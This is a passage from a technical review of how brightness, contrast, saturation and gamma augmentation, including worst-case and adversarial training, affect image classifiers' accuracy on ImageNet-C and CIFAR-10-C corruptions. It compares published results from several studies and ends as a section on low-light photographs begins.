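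Adding b to every channel changes a pixel's HSV saturation from S to S · V / (V + b), so the change is largest in dark pixels. For example, subtracting 0.2 from (0.4, 0.36, 0.32) gives (0.2, 0.16, 0.12) and doubles the saturation from 0.2 to 0.4. For such pixels, Hsiung and colleagues' brightness range changes saturation more than their saturation range, which stops at a factor of 1.3. If brightness or gamma training improves accuracy on the saturate corruption, part of the reason may be that the training images varied in saturation.

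### Why coverage suffices in theory

Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, turned coverage into a formal assumption. They let α be the unknown distribution of corruptions at test time and β the distribution that training draws from. The assumption has two parts:

- Any group of corruptions that has a positive probability under α also has a positive probability under β.
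- No corruption from β changes the correct label.

They also assume two classes, a model that can in principle classify every picture correctly, and training that always finds the best fit to its data. Under these conditions, both random and worst-case training are consistent, meaning the error on test corruptions goes to zero as the number of training pictures grows.

For random training, an average error of zero over β means that the model fails on no group of corruptions that β can produce. The first part of the assumption then rules out failures on any group that α can produce. Worst-case training gives the same result more directly, since a model with zero error on the worst corruption has zero error on all the others. With unlimited data, the choice between random and worst-case settings therefore makes no difference if the training range contains the test corruptions.

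With limited data, worst-case training can do better than random training on a test corruption inside the training range. Suppose random training ends with an error of 1 per cent, averaged over its draws, and the test corruption makes up 2 per cent of those draws. All the errors could fall on that corruption, giving it an error of 50 per cent. If worst-case training brought the error on the worst setting down to 1 per cent, no setting in the range could have a higher error. Calian and colleagues make this point more generally: worst-case training minimises an upper bound on the test loss, while random training minimises a substitute that is only as good as the match between α and β. The argument favours worst-case training only if worst-case training reaches a similarly low error on its harder objective, and the losses of clean accuracy in the previous section show that it often doesn't.

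The second part of the assumption rules out settings that make a picture unrecognisable, such as the brightness shift that turns every photograph white. Calian and colleagues therefore also consider inexact coverage, where training covers only some test corruptions and a share u of pictures lies so close to the boundary between classes that a corruption may change the correct label. Their bound on the final error is then

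u + (share of test corruptions outside the training range).

With a limit of 0.2, three of the five severities of ImageNet-C's brightness corruption lie outside the training range, so the bound on average error is at least 60 per cent. An ordinary ResNet-50 already has an average error of about 32 per cent. For contrast, all five severities lie outside the range, and the bound exceeds 100 per cent. The theory gives no useful guarantee when the training range doesn't cover the test corruptions, so experiments are needed to show how well a network performs beyond that range.

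### AdversarialAugment

AdversarialAugment, the method that Calian and colleagues built on this theory, searches for damaging versions of each training picture without a list of image operations. It uses a network that turns one picture into another, such as an autoencoder, which compresses a picture and rebuilds it. With its normal weights the network returns nearly the same picture, and with slightly altered weights it returns a damaged one.

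1. Draw a small random change to the weights of the image network.
2. Run the picture through the altered network, then through the classifier, and compute the classifier's loss.
3. Adjust the weight change in the direction that raises the loss. If the change in any layer exceeds a fixed fraction of the size of that layer's weights, such as 1.5 per cent, shrink it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for ten steps in all on CIFAR-10 and three longer ones on ImageNet.
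5. If the result differs too much from the original by a measure of structural similarity (SSIM), blend it with the original until the difference is acceptable.
6. Train the classifier on the result.

Calian and colleagues used four image networks: EDSR, which enlarges images; CAE, an autoencoder that compresses them; a U-Net trained to fill in missing pixels; and VQ-VAE, an autoencoder that rebuilds images from a fixed set of codes. Their "All" variant divides each batch equally among the four.

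Calian and colleagues tested whether the networks used in AdversarialAugment could reproduce the test corruptions. They took 640 pictures from CIFAR-10-C with their clean originals, and adjusted the weights of EDSR and CAE so that each network turned the clean picture into its corrupted version as closely as possible. Both networks imitated most of the 15 corruptions well, but not brightness or snow. The average SSIM score was 0.91 for EDSR and 0.84 for CAE, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers say that most such networks are poorly suited to global transformations, and suggest replacing the network with a single layer that applies one, such as a geometric layer. A layer with only brightness, contrast and gamma settings would turn AdversarialAugment into worst-case photometric training.

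The ImageNet models are ResNet-50s trained on images reduced to 128 by 128 pixels, to save computation, and tested at 224 by 224. The brightness and contrast columns give plain error rates averaged over the five severities.

| Training | Clean accuracy | mCE | Brightness error | Contrast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.88% | 82.40 | 35.8% | 63.3% |
| AugMix | 74.25% | 77.12 | 34.7% | 46.9% |
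| DeepAugment | 72.25% | 73.04 | 33.8% | 58.2% |
| AdversarialAugment (All) | 73.20% | 75.03 | 31.7% | 48.5% |
| AugMix + DeepAugment | 71.57% | 70.05 | 33.4% | 43.6% |
| AdversarialAugment (All) + AugMix + DeepAugment | 69.26% | 62.90 | 34.1% | 39.6% |

AdversarialAugment alone lowers mCE by 7.4 points compared with standard training, which beats AugMix but not DeepAugment. Its main use is in combination with AugMix and DeepAugment, where it lowers mCE by another 7.15 points. The full combination's clean accuracy is 5.6 points lower than the standard model's. All these models start from a worse baseline than models trained at full size, so their mCE figures are comparable only with each other.

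On its own, AdversarialAugment has the lowest brightness error in the table, even though its networks imitate brightness badly. From clean to brightened pictures, error rises by 10.7 points for the standard model, 9.0 for AugMix and 4.9 for AdversarialAugment. The mismatch between poor imitation and low error may be because the imitation test covered only two of the four networks, and on tiny pictures. A classifier trained with only the U-Net, which that test left out, loses 4.8 points on brightened pictures, compared with 6.7 for one trained with only EDSR. Close imitation may also be unnecessary, since the pictures that Calian and colleagues show contain global colour shifts. On contrast, AugMix does slightly better than AdversarialAugment, although none of its operations sets contrast directly.

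A separate experiment on CIFAR-10 holds coverage fixed and varies only the number of search steps. All the classifiers train with EDSR under the same limit on weight changes. With zero steps, training uses the random starting change to the weights.

| Search steps | Clean error | Average corruption error | Brightness error | Contrast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AdversarialAugment | 8.83% | 29.37% | 10.1% | 28.6% |
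| 0 (random change) | 8.99% | 28.35% | 10.5% | 28.2% |
| 2 | 7.87% | 17.91% | 8.5% | 12.6% |
| 4 | 6.99% | 14.91% | 7.4% | 13.7% |
| 10 | 6.63% | 15.47% | 7.0% | 14.9% |

Random changes to EDSR's weights do almost nothing, while the search halves the average error. Calian and colleagues conclude that random sampling is not enough. But EDSR has about 1.4 million weights, and a small random change to all of them almost never resembles the damaging change that a search finds. The random changes are also weaker, because the program draws their size uniformly between zero and the limit. The search is unlikely to have the same advantage with one to three photometric settings, which random draws cover far better. Even with EDSR, four search steps were enough, and two steps gave the lowest error on contrast.

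The width of the range mattered little in another test on CIFAR-10. Calian and colleagues varied the limit on weight changes from 0.5 to 1.5 times its usual value for the combination with AugMix and DeepAugment. The average corruption error stayed between 7.83 and 8.41 per cent, with no steady trend. The choice of image network made a larger difference. CAE and VQ-VAE severely blur pictures this small. Classifiers trained with either one alone had clean accuracies of 75 and 78 per cent, against 91 per cent for standard training. These networks probably violated the second part of the coverage assumption by making some pictures unrecognisable.

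### Whether similarity predicts the error

Coverage as a yes-or-no condition is too crude for real networks, which often cope with changes slightly outside the training range. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured it as a distance. They take a classifier trained with only basic augmentation and use its last hidden layer as a list of features. For any image change t, they compute f(t), the average difference between the features of the changed and unchanged pictures. The distance from an augmentation scheme to a corruption is then

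minimum over sampled augmentations a of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖,

where c stands for random instances of the corruption. Because of the minimum, a scheme counts as close if any of its 100,000 sampled augmentations is close, even if the rest are far away.

They then built 512 schemes from every subset of AugMix's nine operations and trained a Wide ResNet with each. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so schemes with closer augmentations usually had lower errors. The correlation was 0.66 for contrast but only 0.27 for brightness, and the brightness figure fell to 0.08 when a different network supplied the features. Mintun and colleagues suggest that brightness is a single statistic that varies a lot between pictures, so their features may represent it poorly. Another likely reason is that brightness corruption on CIFAR-10-C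 raises the error of Calian and colleagues' standard model by only 1.3 points, which leaves little for any scheme to improve. On this evidence, distance helps to predict gains on contrast but not on brightness.

They also tested how often augmentations close to the test corruption must appear in training. When they trained on a mix of impulse noise and motion blur and tested on impulse noise, the error stayed low until almost none of the training images were noisy. They then sorted 100,000 AugMix augmentations by their distance to CIFAR-10-C and trained on fixed subsets. A random subset of about 1,000 matched full AugMix. Using only the closest augmentations lowered the error by about 1 point, while using only the farthest raised it by about 5 points.

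If the result for AugMix carries over to worst-case training, drawing strong settings more often, as a search does, would bring a small gain, and extending the contrast range from 0.7 down to 0.4 or 0.2 would bring a larger one. Mintun and colleagues did not test this prediction, because they did not vary the strength of a single photometric change.

Their second result shows how much gains can depend on the test. They made 30 new corruptions, such as sparkles and checkerboards, and selected the ten farthest from ImageNet-C while keeping an ordinary model's average error about the same as on ImageNet-C. On the new set, ImageNet-C̄, the advantage over ordinary training shrank from 8.9 to 5.3 points for AugMix and from 8.8 to 1.1 for Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches. Five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop, so the new set is probably not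 harder in general. None of the ten corruptions is a global photometric change, so the results support the argument about similarity but don't test brightness or contrast training.

### Whether this is training on the test

If coverage matters most, training on the test corruptions is the easiest way to get a good score. Mintun and colleagues point out that a model can trivially adapt to known corruptions by using them as augmentations, and that the resulting score is weak evidence of robustness to unknown ones. For the same reason, Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on ImageNet-C's corruptions, and photometric training comes close to doing so.

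A common precaution is to remove training operations that overlap with the test corruptions. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) did this with AutoAugment and still found a large improvement on CIFAR-10-C. Mintun and colleagues doubt that this is enough. In a small experiment, training on mixtures of rotated or shifted copies of a picture lowered the error on motion blur, because overlaid shifted copies look like blur, while colour operations gave no gain. They recommend taking the same care with training operations that resemble the test corruptions as with identical ones.

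Photometric training can be defended on the grounds that brightness and contrast changes are predictable. Anyone who puts a classifier behind a camera knows that the light will vary, and leaving such changes out of training to keep the test corruptions unseen would make the classifier perform worse in use. When the question is whether a model copes with changing light, the training changes are meant to resemble the test changes.

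This defence justifies the type of change used in training but not its strength. A photographer can predict that some pictures will be low in contrast, but would have to read ImageNet-C's code to know that the test goes down to a factor of 0.05. Setting the training range to match that number is tuning on the test. Presenting a lower mCE from photometric training as general robustness would also be misleading, because in Sehwag and colleagues' experiments such training gave almost no protection against noise, blur or weather.

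Using the test corruptions in training doesn't guarantee the best score, either. Calian and colleagues cite work by Wong and Kolter, who trained generative networks on some of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions and then trained classifiers on the networks' output. The classifiers' average error was 9.5 to 9.7 per cent, compared with 7.83 per cent for AdversarialAugment combined with AugMix and DeepAugment, which used none of the test corruptions. This comparison is weak because the classifiers may differ in other ways.

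It is better to report results with and without the overlap. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (Efe and Temizel, 2026) does this for a system that finds missing or wrongly combined parts in product photographs. The test leaves each picture unchanged, darkens it or zooms out. Efe and Temizel measure AUROC, the probability that a faulty product gets a higher anomaly score than a good one.

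| Training | Clean pictures | Altered test |
|---|---|---|
| With brightness and zoom-out augmentation | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Without either | 93.2% | 92.5% |

The overlapping augmentations add 1.6 points on altered pictures and 1.7 on clean ones, so the drop from clean to altered pictures is almost the same with or without them. The augmentations therefore seem to have improved the detector in general rather than prepared it for the test. The older detectors tested lost between 9.7 and 34.1 points.

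The objection largely doesn't apply when comparing worst-case training with random jitter over the same training range, because both then have equal access to the test corruptions. It still applies to a comparison with AugMix, whose published version leaves out brightness, contrast and saturation operations, so that comparison needs an AugMix baseline with those operations switched on over the same range.

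The training range also needs to be chosen without using the test corruptions. Mintun and colleagues propose tuning on a separate validation set of corruptions that differ from those in the final test. They don't think ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions, which include saturate, can serve this purpose, because those four are too similar to the other 15.

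## Measured accuracy on the brightness, contrast and saturation corruptions

Photometric training can recover only the accuracy lost to a corruption. Based on its CE scores, an ordinary ResNet-50 loses about 8 points on ImageNet-C's brightness corruption and 37 on contrast. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) confirmed this in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, where they directly measured errors of 32.0 per cent on brightness and 60.9 per cent on contrast.

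If a method removed all the harm from brightness and contrast corruption without improving clean accuracy, its error on both would equal the clean error of 23.9 per cent. Dividing by AlexNet's errors gives the lowest CE such a method could reach, which is 42 for brightness (23.9/56.5) and 28 for contrast (23.9/85.3). These reductions of 15 and 43 points would lower mCE, an average over 15 corruptions, by about 3.8 points, from 76.7 to 73. AugMix lowers it by 11 points, mostly through gains on noise, blur and the other digital corruptions.

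### Where the contrast loss comes from

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, report accuracy on the contrast corruption at each severity for an Inception v3 with 75.9 per cent accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures. They tested it both on pictures altered in memory and on the released JPEG files.

| Severity | Contrast factor | Accuracy, altered in memory | Accuracy, released JPEG files |
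|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 68.2% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 63.4% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 53.9% | 42.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 30.7% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 9.7% | 3.4% |

Severities 4 and 5 cause two thirds of the accuracy loss on the JPEG files. Most of the possible improvement is therefore at contrast factors of 0.1 and below, which colour jitter at strength 0.4 never produces.

JPEG compression lowers this network's accuracy by 9 points on average and by 14 at severity 4. The loss is large because compression leaves small errors in the pixel values, and at a contrast factor of 0.1 the differences between the picture's own pixels are not much larger than those errors. The errors are absent from training when the program lowers contrast in memory and passes the result straight to the network, so even a training range that goes down to 0.05 would cover the released test pictures only approximately.

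### Scores by training method

The next table combines results from Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues' *The Many Faces of Robustness*, from Rusak and colleagues, and from Shu, Wu and colleagues' *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations*. Speckle-noise training adds random grain to the pictures, and style transfer repaints them in the style of other images. Adversarial noise training searches for damaging noise, and AdvBN searches for damaging changes to the network's internal features. The last two columns show how many percentage points each corruption adds to the clean error. They come from rounded CE values, so they can be off by about half a point.

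| Network and training | Clean error | Brightness CE | Contrast CE | Added by brightness | Added by contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 23.9% | 57 | 71 | 8 | 37 |
| ResNet-50, speckle noise | 24.2% | 57 | 70 | 8 | 36 |
| ResNet-50, style transfer | 25.4% | 58 | 66 | 7 | 31 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 22.5% | 54 | 57 | 8 | 26 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 23.3% | 51 | 61 | 6 | 29 |
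| ResNet-50, DeepAugment + AugMix | 24.2% | 52 | 48 | 5 | 17 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial noise | 24.0% | 53 | 67 | 6 | 33 |
| ResNet-50, AdvBN | 23.0% | 54 | 66 | 8 | 33 |
| ResNet-50, pixel-wise adversarial | 46.2% | 104 | 111 | 13 | 48 |
| ResNet-50, pretraining on 10 times the data | 22.4% | 53 | 53 | 8 | 23 |
| ResNet-152, standard | 21.7% | 51 | 67 | 7 | 35 |
| ResNeXt-101, standard | 20.7% | 50 | 66 | 8 | 36 |
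| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment + AugMix | 20.1% | 43 | 39 | 4 | 13 |
| ResNeXt-101, pretraining on 1,000 times the data | 17.8% | 37 | 41 | 3 | 17 |

On brightness, the ResNet-50s trained without a pixel-wise attack all score between 51 and 58. AugMix lowers the error on brightened pictures by 1.7 points, but it also lowers the clean error by 1.4, so hardly any of the gain is specific to brightness. DeepAugment lowers the error by 3.4 points on brightened pictures and 0.6 on clean ones.

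The methods differ much more on contrast. AugMix lowers the error by 12 points without any operation that sets contrast, and combining it with DeepAugment lowers the error by 20, to about 41 per cent. Any benefit claimed for worst-case contrast training on ImageNet-C should be compared with that figure and with the effect of extra data. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of ImageNet photographs, gives a lower contrast error than AugMix does. The larger standard networks, ResNet-152 and ResNeXt-101, make fewer mistakes than the ResNet-50 on every kind of picture, but low contrast adds about as much to their error as to the ResNet-50's.

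AdversarialAugment is missing from the table because Calian and colleagues trained their networks on smaller images. All the scores date from 2021 or earlier. Many newer models train on far more images, and the last row suggests that photometric training may recover less accuracy in such models, but confirming this would require their scores on these corruptions.

The table has no row for plain colour jitter because none of the three studies trained a network that way. For learned augmentation policies, only overall scores are available. Shu and colleagues report an mCE of 72.1 after 20 passes of fine-tuning with AutoAugment and 68.7 for Fast AutoAugment, a version with a quicker search, against 76.7 for standard training. These totals don't isolate the effect of the few contrast operations in such policies. No published experiment seems to have trained a network on its worst brightness,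 contrast or gamma setting and then tested it on ImageNet-C.

Results for saturate are also missing, because all three studies report only the 15 standard corruptions. AlexNet's error on saturate is 65.8 per cent, so a ResNet-50 unharmed by saturation changes would have a CE of 36, but the CE of the networks in these studies is unknown.

### Pixel-wise adversarial training and the collapse on low contrast

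Pixel-wise adversarial training, the best-known kind of worst-case training, has the worst scores in the table. *The Many Faces of Robustness*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, reports a contrast CE of 111 for the pixel-wise adversarial ResNet-50, which means an error of about 95 per cent. The model does worse than AlexNet on both photometric corruptions.

Rusak and colleagues found the same pattern in two other adversarially trained ImageNet networks, and Ford and colleagues found a weaker version of it on CIFAR-10-C. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severities.

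| Network and test | Training | Brightness | Contrast | Fog | All corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | Standard | 68.0% | 39.1% | 45.8% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | Pixel-wise | 51.1% | 7.8% | 5.8% | 29.1% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet-C | Standard | 71.2% | 42.8% | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet-C | Pixel-wise | 58.8% | 9.3% | 4.6% | 35.0% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10-C | Standard | 94.0% | 92.2% | 90.4% | 76.3% |
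| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10-C | Pixel-wise | 87.1% | 77.0% | 72.7% | 80.9% |

The losses on brightened images mostly reflect lower accuracy overall. The pixel-wise ResNet-50 classifies 60.5 per cent of clean images correctly and keeps 84 per cent of that accuracy on brightened images, compared with 89 per cent for the standard network. On low-contrast images, however, it keeps 13 per cent of its clean accuracy, compared with 51 per cent for the standard network. Fog, which also washes out images, reduces accuracy about as much as low contrast does.

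On CIFAR-10-C, pixel-wise training raises average accuracy over all corruptions but lowers it on contrast, fog and brightness. At the most severe contrast setting, accuracy falls from 85.7 to 55.3 per cent. Because an average over many corruptions can hide a large drop in accuracy on photometric corruptions, Ford and colleagues recommend testing on a broad set of corruptions.

Part of the collapse occurs because the contrast corruption leaves only a narrow range of pixel values. At severity 5, it squeezes a channel with a mean of 0.5 to within about 6 levels out of 255 of that mean. An attacker who may move each pixel value by 4 levels, the limit Hsiung and colleagues used on ImageNet, could set every value that originally lay between about 0.19 and 0.81 to the mean. With 8 levels, the attacker could turn the whole picture plain grey. A network that has learned to ignore differences of this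 size will also ignore most of what remains of the picture. The argument is incomplete, because training enforces this insensitivity only around ordinary pictures, not faded ones.

### The Fourier account

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, which also tested AutoAugment on CIFAR-10-C, explains the pattern in terms of frequency. The Fourier transform expresses each colour channel of an image as its mean plus a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture, like the shading of a sky, and high-frequency waves carry fine detail such as fur or gravel. In photographs, the low-frequency waves are much stronger than the high-frequency ones.

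Adding the same number to every pixel changes only the mean, which counts as frequency zero. Lowering contrast leaves the mean alone and multiplies every wave by the factor c, so the change to the picture is

x′ − x = −(1 − c) · (x − m).

This is a faded negative of the picture, so its energy is at the same frequencies as the picture's, mostly low ones. Pixel noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies.

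The paper's central finding is that pixel-wise adversarial training and Gaussian noise training both make networks more robust to corruptions that are mainly high-frequency, and less robust to those that are mainly low-frequency, such as fog and contrast. The proposed reason is that small pixel changes easily mask weak high-frequency detail. For example, a change of 0.01 per pixel can flatten a texture that alternates between 0.49 and 0.51, but it barely affects a slow ramp from 0.2 to 0.8. A network trained under such changes learns to rely on the ramp, which makes it more vulnerable to corruptions that alter ramps.

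This account fits the results on fog. It explains contrast less well, because lowering contrast shrinks fine detail by the same factor as the ramp, so a network that relies on detail should also lose accuracy. It also explains little about brightness, because the standard network loses so few points there.

Noise training can lower contrast accuracy, but it doesn't always. Ford and colleagues added Gaussian noise of random strength, with a maximum standard deviation of 0.1, to every CIFAR-10 training picture, and contrast accuracy fell from 92.2 to 58.9 per cent. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with stronger noise, but added it to only half of the pictures in each batch. Contrast accuracy stayed at 39 per cent, while accuracy over all corruptions rose from 39.2 to 49.4 per cent. The clean half of each batch may protect contrast accuracy.

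The effect of noise training on contrast accuracy also depends on the test files. When ImageNet images were corrupted in memory, noise training lowered the accuracy of Ford and colleagues' Inception v3 on contrast by about 6 points. On the released JPEG files, the standard network was already much less accurate, and the standard and noise-trained networks had almost the same accuracy.

### Smaller perturbations

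The adversarially trained networks in these comparisons came from work on security, which uses fairly large perturbations. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, instead tuned the perturbation size for robustness to corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, a ResNet-18 trained against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value averaged 73.8 per cent accuracy, slightly below the 74.6 per cent from standard training. Training with a limit of 1/255 gave 82.7 per cent.

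They got slightly better results by instead limiting the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all 3,072 pixel values. A limit, or radius, of 0.1 allows a typical change of about half a brightness level per value. The table gives accuracy for several radii.

| Radius | Typical change, in levels of 255 | Brightness | Contrast | All 15 corruptions |
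|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 0 | 93.3% | 76.4% | 74.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 93.2% | 72.3% | 78.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 93.0% | 65.9% | 81.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 92.0% | 63.5% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 85.4% | 50.5% | 79.4% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 73.7% |

Average accuracy improves by almost 9 points at the best radius, but contrast accuracy falls with every increase in radius. It drops 4 points even at a radius of 0.01, where the typical change is a twentieth of a level, too small for an image file to store. The flattening argument can't explain a loss at that radius, because an attacker that weak could not remove any visible part of a faded picture. The Fourier account explains it better, because it requires only a shift in which features the network prefers.

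On 100 ImageNet classes the gain was much smaller. Tuned adversarial training raised average corruption accuracy from 47.5 to 48.4 per cent and lowered clean accuracy from 86.6 to 86.3 per cent. In most of the experiments, the radius was also chosen by its accuracy on the test corruptions. When Kireev and colleagues instead chose it using CIFAR-10-C's four extra corruptions, which include saturate, they got the same radius for all but one method. However, an average over the four doesn't show the effect on saturation alone.

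The table's baseline also differs from that of Ford and colleagues, scoring 76.4 per cent on CIFAR-10-C's contrast corruption where their standard network reached 92.2. The two studies used different architectures, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of 16 points when their brightness scores are within a point of each other. The cause may be preprocessing, because rescaling each picture to a fixed mean and spread undoes most of a contrast change before the picture reaches the network. It is worth checking for this step when testing contrast training, since it could make the training look pointless or produce gains that are wrongly credited to the training.

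AdvProp, an adversarial training method, largely avoids the photometric losses. Like AugMax's layers, it keeps separate batch normalisation statistics for clean and adversarial images. In Kireev and colleagues' tests it reached 92.8 per cent on brightness and 88.2 per cent on fog, almost the same as standard training. It reached 68.6 per cent on contrast, about 5 points more than adversarial training at radius 0.1, and averaged 82.9 per cent over all corruptions. Part of the accuracy loss in other adversarial training may therefore come from using the same normalisation for clean and adversarial images.

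Kireev and colleagues' explanation of why adversarial training does better than random noise doesn't carry over to brightness. In 3,072 dimensions, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 nearly always has a length close to 0.1 · √3,072, or 5.5, and draws half as strong practically never happen. A network trained only on such noise can adapt to that one strength, and Kireev and colleagues found that such a network had a lower loss at its training strength than on pictures with less noise. An adversarial objective instead limits the loss everywhere inside the radius. Random brightness has only one dimension, and half of the draws from ±0.2 are weaker than 0.1, so ordinary jitter already trains on mild changes.

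These results are also somewhat encouraging for worst-case training. Kireev and colleagues' attack takes a single step that always ends on the boundary of the allowed region, much as a brightness search often ends at the edge of its range, yet their networks stayed accurate on weaker changes. However, a radius of 0.1 is tiny compared with a brightness shift of 0.2 applied to every pixel.

### Searched noise against random noise

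Rusak and colleagues came closest on ImageNet-C to comparing searched and random settings from one family of changes, in their case noise applied independently to each pixel. Adversarial noise training (ANT) trains a small second network to turn random numbers into noise that raises the classifier's loss. It searches for a damaging distribution of noise rather than a damaging pattern for each picture.

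Each training batch contains 50 per cent clean pictures, 30 per cent with noise from the current generator and 20 per cent with noise from earlier generators. The program starts a new generator about three times per pass through the training set, so that the search doesn't get stuck. On average, the noise has the same total size as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the strength that had worked best for random noise. The two methods therefore differ mainly in the shape of the noise distribution.

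| ResNet-50 training | Clean | Brightness | Contrast | All corruptions | Without noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 68% | 39% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Random Gaussian noise | 75.9% | 68% | 39% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| ANT | 76.0% | 70% | 43% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| ANT without earlier generators | 75.7% | 68% | 39% | 48.9% | 46.5% |

Random noise provides 10.2 of the 11.9 points that ANT gains over all corruptions. ANT's search adds only 0.6 points across the corruptions that don't involve noise. Although noise is not a photometric change, the search adds 4 points on contrast and 2 on brightness, where random noise gains nothing.

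Without the earlier generators, ANT loses its advantage and does slightly worse than random noise. Volpi and Murino's searches also kept old chains in the training list. A photometric search that trains only on the current worst setting might lose its benefit in the same way, because the network can forget settings it handled well earlier.

### AdvBN: worst-case contrast inside the network

Shu and colleagues moved the search from the picture to the network's internal features, with the aim of making classifiers robust to changes in style and lighting. Each feature channel f has a mean μ over the batch, and their method, Adversarial Batch Normalization (AdvBN), replaces the channel by

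f′ = δ_σ · (f − μ) + δ_μ · μ.

With δ_μ = 1, this is the formula for contrast around the mean, applied to a feature channel instead of a colour channel. The factor δ_μ scales the mean, as a brightness factor does. AdvBN is therefore close to worst-case photometric training, except that every channel gets its own two factors. Shu and colleagues apply it at a ResNet-50 layer with 256 channels, so the whole batch shares 512 free factors.

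1. Run a batch through the early layers of a pretrained network to get the features.
2. Compute the loss with the current factors and its derivative with respect to each factor.
3. Move every factor by 0.2 in the direction that raises the loss, and keep it between −0.1 and 2.1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for six moves in all.
5. Update the later layers on the sum of the loss for the altered features and the loss for the original ones, with separate normalisation statistics for each.

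The early layers don't change, and 20 passes through the training set are enough. Training took about 48 hours on four GPUs. The range of the factor δ_σ is very wide, since a value of 0 makes a channel completely flat.

AdvBN lowers mCE from 76.7 to 72.7 and raises clean accuracy from 76.1 to 77.0 per cent. Brightness CE falls by 3 points and contrast CE by 5, compared with an average of 4 over all 15 corruptions. Noise and pixelation improve by 5 or 6 points. AdvBN in effect searches over feature brightness and contrast, but its gains on the brightness and contrast corruptions are about the same as on most others.

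Shu and colleagues also added AdvBN to networks trained with other augmentation. They report that mCE falls from 72.1 to 68.6 with AutoAugment, stays at 68.7 with Fast AutoAugment, and falls from 68.4 to 64.6 with AugMix. The AugMix comparison seems to overstate the gain. Their error rates for the AugMix network at each severity, divided by AlexNet's, give an mCE of 65.3, not the reported 68.4. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues also report 65.3. The same calculation for AugMix with AdvBN reproduces the reported 64.6, so by this method AdvBN lowers AugMix's mCE by 0.7 points, not 3.8.

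The same error rates show what happens to the photometric corruptions.

| Error at severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, AugMix | 25% | 26% | 29% | 33% | 40% | 30.6% |
| Brightness, AugMix + AdvBN | 24% | 25% | 28% | 32% | 37% | 29.2% |
| Contrast, AugMix | 29% | 33% | 39% | 59% | 85% | 49.0% |
| Contrast, AugMix + AdvBN | 29% | 33% | 41% | 63% | 87% | 50.6% |

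Accuracy on the brightness corruption improves slightly at every severity, while accuracy on contrast falls from severity 3 onwards. One possible reason for the fall is that rounding and JPEG compression remove detail from severely faded images before they reach the network, and training the later layers to tolerate rescaled features can't restore it. Altering the images themselves during training would at least expose the network to faded ones.

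### Gamma and pixel attacks

None of these experiments trains on gamma. In a related study, *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) changed a whole data set, trained a new network on the changed pictures and tested it on pictures changed in the same way. Clean accuracy after standard training was about the same for every version of the data, but robust accuracy after pixel-wise adversarial training was very different between versions, and on CIFAR-10 it depended on the gamma value.

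Clean accuracy hardly changes because gamma is invertible. The best possible classifier for the changed pictures can undo the gamma and classify the originals, so it makes exactly as many mistakes as before. Gamma does change the problem for a pixel-wise attacker, because it stretches some differences and shrinks others. With γ = 2, a value x becomes x², and a small change of ε in the new value corresponds to a change of ε/(2x) in the old one. Measured in the old values, the attacker's limit is five times as large at x = 0.1 and a little over half as large at x = 0.9, so dark regions become easier to attack and light regions harder.

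Ding and colleagues compare two simple tasks on pictures whose pixel values are random and uniform between 0 and 1. In the first, the label depends on whether the first pixel value is above 0.5. An attacker with a limit of 8/255 can change the answer only when that value is close to 0.5, which happens for about 6 per cent of pictures. In the second, the label depends on whether the average of all the values is above 0.5. That average is almost always very close to 0.5 when there are many values, so a uniform brightness shift is usually enough to change the answer. By their formula, the attacker can flip at least 92 per cent of pictures with 3,072 values. Both tasks have a perfect classifier, and an invertible map turns one task into the other.

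The example shows that clean accuracy can completely hide a dependence on brightness, although real photographs are not random pixels and an object classifier shouldn't depend on average brightness. Ding and colleagues' gamma result shows that a network can learn equally well when it is trained on pictures at another gamma. It doesn't show how a network trained at one gamma performs at another, which is what a classifier faces when its camera or lighting changes after training.

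## Photographs taken in low light

The light dims every evening for many cameras, but ImageNet-C's brightness scores give little evidence of how well a classifier handles dark images, because that corruption only lightens pictures. Night photographs are a harder test than synthetic changes to brightness, contrast and gamma, because they contain kinds of damage that those changes cannot produce.

### What a dark photograph contains

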